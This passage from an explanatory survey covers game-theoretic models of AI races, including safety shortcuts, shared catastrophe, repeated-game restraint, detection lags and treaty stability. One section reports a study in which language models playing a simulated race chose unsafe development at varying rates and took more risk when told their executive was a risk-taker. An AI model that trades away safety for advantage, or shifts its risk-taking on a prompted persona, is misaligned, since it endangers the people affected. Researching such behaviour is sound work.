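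These results depend on assumptions such as the level of enmity between teams. With less enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge (bottom row of the table). The case in which a team does not know its own capability may also no longer be possible. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test scores with each new model are closer to the case of public knowledge.

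Good information about a rival was the remedy in the stag hunt, but here it can do harm. The stag hunt calls for knowing whether the rival is holding back, while the harm here comes from knowing how close the rival is. Inspectors who check a company's safety work could easily learn both, so an agreement may have to limit what they pass on. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

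The assumption that the highest score always wins also matters a lot. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) replaces it with a contest that luck can decide. Two states each have a performance k = x − s, and the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent of the time when m is 50.

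When m is low, cutting corners barely changes the odds of winning, so it is hardly worthwhile. As m approaches 0, both states choose full safety. As m rises, a small lead becomes more valuable and the race usually becomes more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, which means above m = 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the harm of learning that it is close. A state that does not know even its own capability is still at least as safe as one that does.

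They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would require, and American spending rose steeply. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would by itself explain much of the hurry.

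Their missile example shows how openness can help. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles, while it had 40.

AI is probably nearer the decisive end if developers can predict how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. But a rival can also gain from an unexpected idea, so m would be hard to estimate.

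Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state controls only part of the risk, so it takes less care. In a race between two states that know nothing about capabilities, with µ = 1, maximum enmity and no luck, each state chooses s = 0.25 instead of 0.5 if their precautions count equally towards overall safety. The chance of disaster then rises from 50 to 75 percent.

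### More racers

In Armstrong's formula for total ignorance, every extra team raises the risk, but under private knowledge, extra teams can lower it when skill counts for a lot. At µ = 10 and e = 1, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak.

But adding a team in this model also adds a new draw from the pool of talent, whereas in practice a new company often hires its researchers from existing ones and competes with them for chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. The intuition is that a firm that owns the whole pool has no competitors to beat.

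In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect a loss from reaching AGI, much like the states in Tan's suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A regulator would therefore need to know which is the case before giving firms computing power or taking it away. The model also shows that mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices or a cautious public competitor can each help in some conditions.

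### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much an agreement would slow the race. In its model, three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They use 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

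The hazard along the way is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. The hazard rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been.

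Gan uses "the value of a month" to mean the hazard that a month's delay removes. When one of the three laboratories delays alone, it reduces only its own third of the hazard. It also loses 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the commercial prize. Delaying alone is therefore worthwhile only if the value of a month is at least about 8.3 percent, three times the laboratory's combined loss of 2.75 percent. A common rule that delays all three laboratories reduces the whole hazard and leaves their odds of winning unchanged, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percent.

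| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets the share | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 even a 0.06 percent share is about three times the computing power that a racing laboratory devotes to research at the start.

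The contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, and the hazard that laboratories ignore explains the other 35 percent. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the prize stops rewarding speed while each laboratory still ignores two thirds of its hazard, 91 percent of the difference disappears. If each laboratory first has to count its whole hazard, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same prize.

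Adding laboratories raises the risk in Gan's model too, although each one also brings its own computing power. Two racing laboratories take about 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months and face an 81 percent chance.

One laboratory that holds back alone achieves little. If it adopts the common rule's share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. More safety work also has only a modest effect without a limit on speed, which is why Gan expects the audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 not to slow the race. If all three laboratories devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety, they respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common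 rule with the same share of computing power for safety, it falls to 4.1 percent.

In its ideal form, open publication would end the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same knowledge and none could win the prize by moving faster. Each laboratory's research would also bring everyone closer to danger, and the laboratory would bear that danger in full proportion to what it gained from the technology arriving earlier. It would then make the same choice that the common rule prescribes.

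This differs from the public knowledge in Armstrong's model, where teams learn how far ahead a rival is but not how it got there. Real publication would fall short of the ideal, because a delay of a few months preserves a head start and a company can keep its best results to itself. Published findings also reach foreign rivals and anyone who wants to misuse them, and Gan's model leaves out both problems.

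The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend exactly 50 percent on research. The model's result is how far a common rule would move them from that level. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

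The fit fails if the starting risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the uncounted hazard are then enough to push laboratories beyond the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but points out that the risk at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. The fit also fails if the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed. In that case, laboratories race at the highest possible speed if the contest stays as strong as before.

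Gan's conclusions depend most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slower progress would only mean more months of exposure, and laboratories would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. People who think safety research needs the most advanced models would expect less benefit from a delay at the start. Gan also holds each laboratory to one constant share, while a model by Fudenberg and Koh lets two firms adjust their pace over time.

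### What people do in a simulated race

All these models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired about 340 online participants, each playing a company. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe.

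A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100, and players who tied split it. Only a winner risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Both of the experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60 percent, and players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict how they raced.

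The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who never does wins by half a step and takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk. The player's expected payoff is about 109 if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 103 if it is 60 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent, while two players who stay safe throughout get 59 each. The temptation to choose Unsafe once is therefore almost as strong in the most dangerous version as in the safest.

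Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that imitation was the clearest. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind leads to recklessness. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's opening move. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The experimenters had not planned these comparisons, so a new experiment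 would have to confirm them.

A reckless winner also risked only his own money, so the experiment had no equivalent of the shared catastrophe in Gan's model. It provides some evidence about whether people match a rival's speed, but little about whether they would hold back to protect everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race in August with seven language models as players. The team included both of the earlier experimenters. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

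GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, almost the same as people, but its choices followed a different pattern. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people chose and a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano chose. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's into two.

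Telling a model that its executive was a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models, and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Those races used a different payoff rule for each number of players, so they do not test the prediction that adding competitors increases risk-taking.

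## When the threat of a renewed race sustains restraint

The payoff tables describe parties that choose once, but rival companies and states choose repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices. A party tempted to race must therefore expect that if it does, its rival will stop holding back too.

### How much patience restraint takes

In the prisoner's dilemma table, a lone racer gets 5 (T), and each party gets 3 under mutual restraint (R) and 1 under mutual racing (P). Suppose the parties play this game every year, with no known end. Both follow a trigger strategy: they restrain themselves until either one races, and then both race forever.

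With a discount factor of δ, restraint brings R every year and is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Racing brings T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a side earns 5 in a round when it races alone, 3 when both sides show restraint and 1 when both race. The threat of a renewed race then sustains restraint only if δ, the weight each side gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 in total and racing 14. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so each side does better by racing.

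The discount factor has to reflect both a government's impatience and the chance that the agreement will survive. A government may give next year's payoff a weight of 0.9 but see only an even chance that the agreement will outlast the next election. Its effective discount factor is then 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint, so it races.

The threat to race forever is believable because mutual racing is itself an equilibrium, so each party has reason to carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this kind of strategy to the economist James Friedman. Their prisoner's dilemma example also has a threshold of one half, below which the only equilibrium is to race every time.

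Restraint is harder to sustain when violations are discovered slowly. If the other parties take k years to discover a violation (the detection lag), the violator gets T in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At δ = 0.9, restraint holds with a lag of six years but not seven. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for states that can act at any moment, and points out that nobody would gain by cheating if states could detect and answer a violation instantly.

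Fearon also shows that lopsided agreements are harder to keep. Suppose two parties divide the 6 they get from mutual restraint as 4 and 2. The favoured party needs a discount factor of only 0.25, but the other needs 0.75.

### Many outcomes become possible

Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the table, that lowest payoff is 1, because a party that always races never gets less.

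This allows some very unequal arrangements. If A always restrains itself and B races every second year, A averages 1.5 and B averages 4. If A is patient, it would accept this over mutual racing, which gives each side an average of 1. Racing every year also remains an equilibrium, so two rivals can still race because each expects the other to, however patient they are.

Restraint can also fail when both parties know which round is the last. Nobody can punish racing in that round, so both race in it. The round before then has no future restraint to protect, so they race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people still often seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that even a small chance that its rival is not purely calculating gives a player a reputation worth protecting. Axelrod (2000) relies on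 players not knowing when the game will end, and Fearon gives the last-round problem little weight because small changes to the game, such as an unknown end, remove it.

### What won Axelrod's tournaments

To find strategies that do well in practice, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in the 1980s in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, traces his interest in game theory to the risk of nuclear war. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes the first tournament, in which each program played every other program, itself and a program that chose at random, for 200 moves a game. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the table.

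The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Many more people entered the second tournament, all of whom knew the results of the first, and *The Evolution of Cooperation* records that Tit for Tat won again. Gaffney (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran that tournament with the surviving Fortran programs and got the same winner. The successful programs tended to cooperate, to respond when the other player defected, and to forgive.

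Tit for Tat punishes more mildly than a trigger strategy, so it needs more patient players. A party facing it can race once, accept a payoff of 0 the next year while the other retaliates, and then return to mutual restraint. The party gains 2 now and loses 3 a year later, so δ must be at least 2/3 to deter this. But mistakes do less damage under Tit for Tat. If one of two Tit for Tat players races by accident, they take turns racing alone and average 2.5 each. Two players with trigger strategies would get 1 each every year after such an accident.

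The tournaments are a poor model of a race in one respect, because Axelrod ranked programs by their total points over all games, not by how many opponents they beat. Tit for Tat won by scoring 600 points with each partner that kept cooperating, though it can never finish a game ahead of its opponent because it never races first. Against a program that always races, it loses by 204 points to 199. A company that repeatedly came second by five points would do well in such a tournament, but it could lose everything in a race where the leader takes the prize.

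### When a race can be won for good

A threat of retaliation is useless if the violator has already won. Suppose that a year of racing alone gives a decisive lead with probability f, and that the winner then gets 5 every year whatever its rival does. If the lead is not decisive, both race from then on. The condition for restraint becomes

δ(1 − f) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With δ = 0.9 and the same payoffs, restraint fails once f is above 44 percent. Above 50 percent, it fails however patient the parties are, because a more patient party also values a permanent win more. Fearon sees this problem in civil wars, where a faction that gains power can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, leaving nobody able to retaliate.

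Companies that release a new model every few months are playing something close to a repeated game, because a firm that falls behind can usually respond with its next model. If some level of AI confers a decisive strategic advantage, the last step to that level is different, because a firm that falls behind may not get another chance to respond. Faster detection helps here too, since a violator has less time to win if a rival notices the violation within a month.

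### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a disaster hazard λ; otherwise there is no danger. A disaster ends the profits of both firms.

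A firm earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, which is smaller than α. Firms discount the future at rate r.

Two simple patterns matter most. In racing, both firms always move at full speed. In pacing, level firms on the threshold both move at speed g and so stay safe. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, firms that start level on it get, per unit of current profit:

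- Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.400, whatever the hazard. The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1.

| Hazard λ | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

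The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, while the hazard reduces expected profits at rate λ. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing, so the game is deadlock and no agreement between them would help. Either firm could secure at least 0.435 by racing, because its rival can't move faster. This hazard is low only relative to the profits, since it means a 26 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that low risk can make racing the only possible outcome, but with these values the proof requires r + λ to be above 5, and here it is 3.3.

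The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α = 1, twice the reduction from slowing together, because its rival keeps taking business from it. But the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader does better to keep racing. With a lead of 0.1, it gets 0.345 from racing throughout, compared with 0.340 from slowing until its rival draws level and then racing again.

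In the middle region, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Both would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, because a rival that expects racing to continue will overtake it. If the firms are level, one firm's slowing down doesn't even reduce the danger, because the rival still crosses the threshold.

### Why a leader might wait

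A leader's prospects improve if its rival will slow down after catching up. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level. This adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm's position. The leader gives up its lead but can then pace safely with its rival.

At a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 gets 0.370 by waiting and 0.345 by racing. If its lead is more than about 0.29, it does better to race forever, because the shared safety would come too late to make up for the profits it would lose by waiting. At a hazard of 1.2, it waits however large its lead is.

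*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a different arrangement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. It finds that when being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

Starting above the threshold makes pacing much harder. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level will pause only if they are no more than about 0.06 past the threshold, which lets safety catch up within 0.12 units of time. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is only about 0.09. The firms' existing capabilities keep endangering them during the pause, and with a constant hazard, going further adds no danger. A hazard that starts low and rises with distance would make a longer pause worthwhile. But the phrase "pacing only" describes firms that reach the threshold together, and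 firms already well past it may keep racing.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because the firms have less growth to gain by going faster than safety allows. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 moves from the racing region to the middle one.

Cooperation between the firms may also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is less than α, which is not the case in the example, two firms in the middle region can sometimes both earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. Each turn exposes both firms and everyone else to the risk of disaster.

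### Progress that rivals cannot see

A trigger strategy can sustain pacing in this model whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff. This requires no further condition on patience, because the rival responds at once, so a lone racer never gets the equivalent of a year at 5 while its rival gets 0.

Companies work on models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models bring profit and risk, and rivals see a capability only when the company deploys it. A company can then race unseen for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps when its rival starts racing too.

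With the hazard at 0.9, the value of a firm's future profits falls at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 while it races against a rival that still paces. After the rival responds, the rate is 2.9. Starting to race in secret is therefore worth

1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × exp(−2.4L).

This reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, at L ≈ 0.61, so pacing can be sustained only if the lag is no longer than that. At a hazard of 0.6, nearer the lower cutoff, the longest lag at which it can be sustained is only about 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, it can be sustained with any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody notices. With a lag of any length, however, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every hazard, so pacing is never the only possible outcome.

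One unit of time is how long the profits of two racing firms take to grow about 2.7-fold. If that is a year, the 0.61-unit limit on the lag is a little over seven months, and if it is ten years, the limit is about six years. The shorter estimate implies oddly impatient firms. With the discount rate r at 3, they would give profits a year away only 5 percent of the weight they give profits today. The model requires r to be above α − β, so even the most patient firms it allows would give them less than 37 percent. Pacing survives longer lags when firms are more patient. If r is 1.5 instead of 3, it survives a lag of up to about 1.4 units.

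The direction of the result depends less on these numbers. If firms reveal internal progress sooner, each has less to gain by racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which evaluates AI systems, could bring about this earlier disclosure. The evaluators Amodei agreed to admit could therefore help sustain an agreement, provided they tell rivals what they learn about a company's pace.

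### Where the model may not fit

The race in this model has no finishing line. A lead brings higher profits, but the follower stays in business and can always retaliate, which makes the case unusually favourable to restraint. A firm that has paused can also start again at any time, whereas *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't reverse a decision to stop.

With more than two firms, a single firm that refuses to pace can push the frontier past the threshold for everyone. If the others respond by racing, they punish themselves as well as that firm.

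UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research predicting that competitors will slow down when one company, on its own, convincingly commits to caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have no such reason to follow, because a given gain in capability raises a firm's profit by the same proportion however capable its rival is. If AI companies hurry mainly because they fear losing to each other, one company's caution could slow its rivals more than that model implies.

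Both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 will race even if its rival believes it is 0.9. The firms must also know where the threshold is. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, uncertainty about a threshold was enough to ruin cooperation.

In the model, safety research progresses at a fixed speed, but a pause would slow it if the research needs the newest AI models. The model also omits free riding, which may occur if companies pay for the research and each leaves the expense to the other.

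Finally, the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted any of society's losses. In the example with a hazard of 0.3, a fairly small extra loss would make racing worth no more than pacing. A disaster would have to cost each firm an additional 0.27 times its profit rate at the time, or about two thirds of what the firm is worth when pacing. A law that made companies pay for damage could have this effect for smaller accidents, but a company that is bankrupt or no longer exists pays nothing.

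### A long future makes bargaining harder

Rivals have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can keep it. Arms and environmental treaties can take many forms, and the parties rarely prefer the same one. Fearon argues that expecting to deal with each other for a long time helps states keep an agreement but can delay their reaching one, because good terms are worth more when they will last.

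In his model, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives way. State 1 gets x from its preferred deal and y from the other, while state 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y. Without a deal, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and both discount the future at 10 percent a year, the expected delay is one year. If they discount it at only 2 percent, the expected delay rises to five years, even though both states lose by waiting and would keep either deal.

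In 1955, during the early Cold War arms race, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memo that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Fearon takes the memo to mean that Dulles found the race costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could get, which would make it deadlock. It can be hard to tell from outside whether rivals are holding out for better terms or don't want a deal.

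Disputes over terms also tend to be more visible than the fear of cheating. States that expect cheating often don't negotiate seriously, so the talks historians can study are mostly about agreements the participants thought they could enforce. A long record of disputes over terms is therefore weak evidence that enforcement is easy.

Fearon's result is less certain when the parties can settle on terms between their two positions. If they can make any offer they like and know each other's interests, most bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is a way to look strong. Fearon supported his theory with selected cases and did not test it statistically.

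The two AI firms in the example face the same conflict. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. Both could immediately slow to the speed of the threshold and keep the gap, or the leader could wait for the follower to catch up. The values below are again per unit of each firm's own current profit.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow at once and keep the gap | 0.400 | 0.400 |
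| The leader waits for the follower | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Either agreement is better for both firms than racing, and the threat of a race could sustain either one if each firm can see the other's progress immediately. But the leader wants to keep the gap, while the follower wants to close it. A government or company that is ahead in AI can therefore sincerely favour restraint and still reject its rival's terms.

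Expected changes in strength also make restraint harder to sustain. The political scientist Tingley studies a party that expects to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit this later. This gives its rival more reason to choose conflict now, and more so the more the rival cares about the future. A state that expects to fall behind in AI may be in the rival's position.

Deadlines can shorten bargaining if the parties believe they are real. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Fearon's model likewise predicts quicker agreement when the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time. If a decisive stage of the AI race is near, the parties have less to gain by holding out for better terms, but they also have less time to punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

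## How many parties a self-enforcing treaty can hold

A party in a two-sided race knows that if it stops holding back, its only rival will probably do the same. In a group of a hundred, one departure may barely change what the other ninety-nine do, in which case each party has little reason to stay. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out how large a group can grow before members lose their incentive to remain.

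A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party wants to join and keep even though no higher authority can compel it to. Finus (2000), in *Game Theory and International Environmental Co-operation*, distinguishes two ways to free ride. A party can stay out, which is a failure of participation, or sign and then break the terms, which is a failure of compliance. Most models deal only with participation. For this reason, McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, find the term "self-enforcing" a little misleading, since it describes whether a coalition holds together and not how its members enforce the terms.

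### Four signatories out of a hundred

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model in which each of N countries either cuts its emissions ("abates") or does not. Abating costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. If c is more than b but less than N × b, no country gains by abating alone, but all would gain if all abated. This is a prisoner's dilemma with N players.

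In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose together to maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider chooses for itself and does not abate. Barrett assumes that signatories always comply, to see whether participation is a problem on its own.

If k countries sign and abate, each of them gets k × b − c. If they don't abate, each gets 0. They therefore abate only if k is at least c/b. Suppose N = 100, b = 1 and c = 3.5. Three signatories would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from abating, so they don't abate. Four would each get 0.5, so they do.

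A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. The treaty with four members passes both tests:

- If a member leaves, the other three stop abating, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.
- If an outsider joins, it has to pay 3.5, and its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5.

A treaty with five members is not internally stable. A member that leaves raises its payoff from 1.5 to 4, because the other four carry on. The stable size is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b.

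Under the stable treaty each signatory gets 0.5 and each of the 96 outsiders gets 4. With full cooperation, everyone would get 96.5.

Every country would rather be one of the 96 that stay out than one of the four that sign. Deciding whether to sign is therefore a game of chicken, although deciding whether to abate is a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries decide one after another, the first 96 refuse and the last four sign because no other countries are left to do so. A government can therefore gain by refusing early and in public.

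### Two leaders, and a third

Suppose there are only two countries, with b = 1 and c = 1.5. If both sign, each gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other would get −0.5 by abating alone, so it stops too, and both get 0. Both therefore sign. The same is true in any two-party dilemma of this kind, because c lies between b and 2b, which makes the stable size two.

This result is encouraging for a race with two clear leaders, such as the United States and China or two AI companies well ahead of the rest. Neither can free ride, because the other would not hold back alone. But the model assumes that each party would notice at once if the other left the treaty.

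Barrett sees a huge difference between a game with two countries and one with three. If a third country faces the same payoffs, two of the three sign and get 0.5 each, while the other stays out and gets 2.

In a race, the outsider would also take the lead that the others give up. Suppose this lowers each signatory's payoff by another 1. Two signatories would then get −0.5 each, so they would not hold back without the third. If the third party stays out, the treaty collapses and it gets 0, but if it signs, all three get 1.5. All three therefore sign. Barrett's model allows for such payoffs, in which a country gains more from others' cooperation if it cooperates too. Such rivalry makes a refusal more damaging but also easier to deter, as long as the third party believes that the other two will not go ahead without it. A third party that prefers an open race to general restraint would still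 refuse.

### Why large gains do not hold a treaty together

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found in two models that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would achieve without cooperating. Barrett's 1998 paper added that countries sustain the least cooperation when they have the most to gain from it. The table shows this for 100 countries with b = 1.

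| Cost of abating | Signatories | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 |
| 50.5 | 51 | 2,524.5 | 4,950 |
| 98.5 | 99 | 148.5 | 150 |

When abating is cheap, four countries are enough to make it worthwhile. Those four will carry on whatever the others do, so the others have no reason to join. When abating is expensive, it pays only if almost everyone takes part. Each member then knows that its exit would end the treaty, but there is little to gain from the treaty in the first place. The treaty captures 4 percent of the possible gain in the first row and 99 percent in the last. (In absolute terms, the treaty with 51 members gains the most.)

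The number of states able to build dangerous AI systems therefore matters a great deal. If there are dozens, and each would benefit enormously from general restraint, the model predicts a small treaty with many free riders. If there are only two or three, large benefits are much less of an obstacle to full participation. This is a reason to seek an agreement before the technology spreads.

### When punishing hurts the punishers

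Repeated dealings can hold a larger group together only if the threat to punish cheating is credible. Suppose all 100 countries follow a trigger strategy, in which they all stop abating forever if anyone cheats. If they are patient enough, nobody cheats, and each gets 96.5 a year. Barrett objects that they would not carry out the threat. After a violation they could meet, forgive the violator and go back to getting 96.5 each instead of 0, so a country that foresees this can cheat safely.

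An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties that have to punish a violation would still rather punish than agree on a fresh start. Barrett therefore turns to a milder strategy called Getting Even, in which a country abates unless some other country has broken the agreement more often than it has. After a single violation, the violator makes amends by abating alone for a year. Each of the others gets b in that year, compared with N × b − c if they forgive at once. They prefer to punish only if

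b ≥ N × b − c, or N ≤ 1 + c/b.

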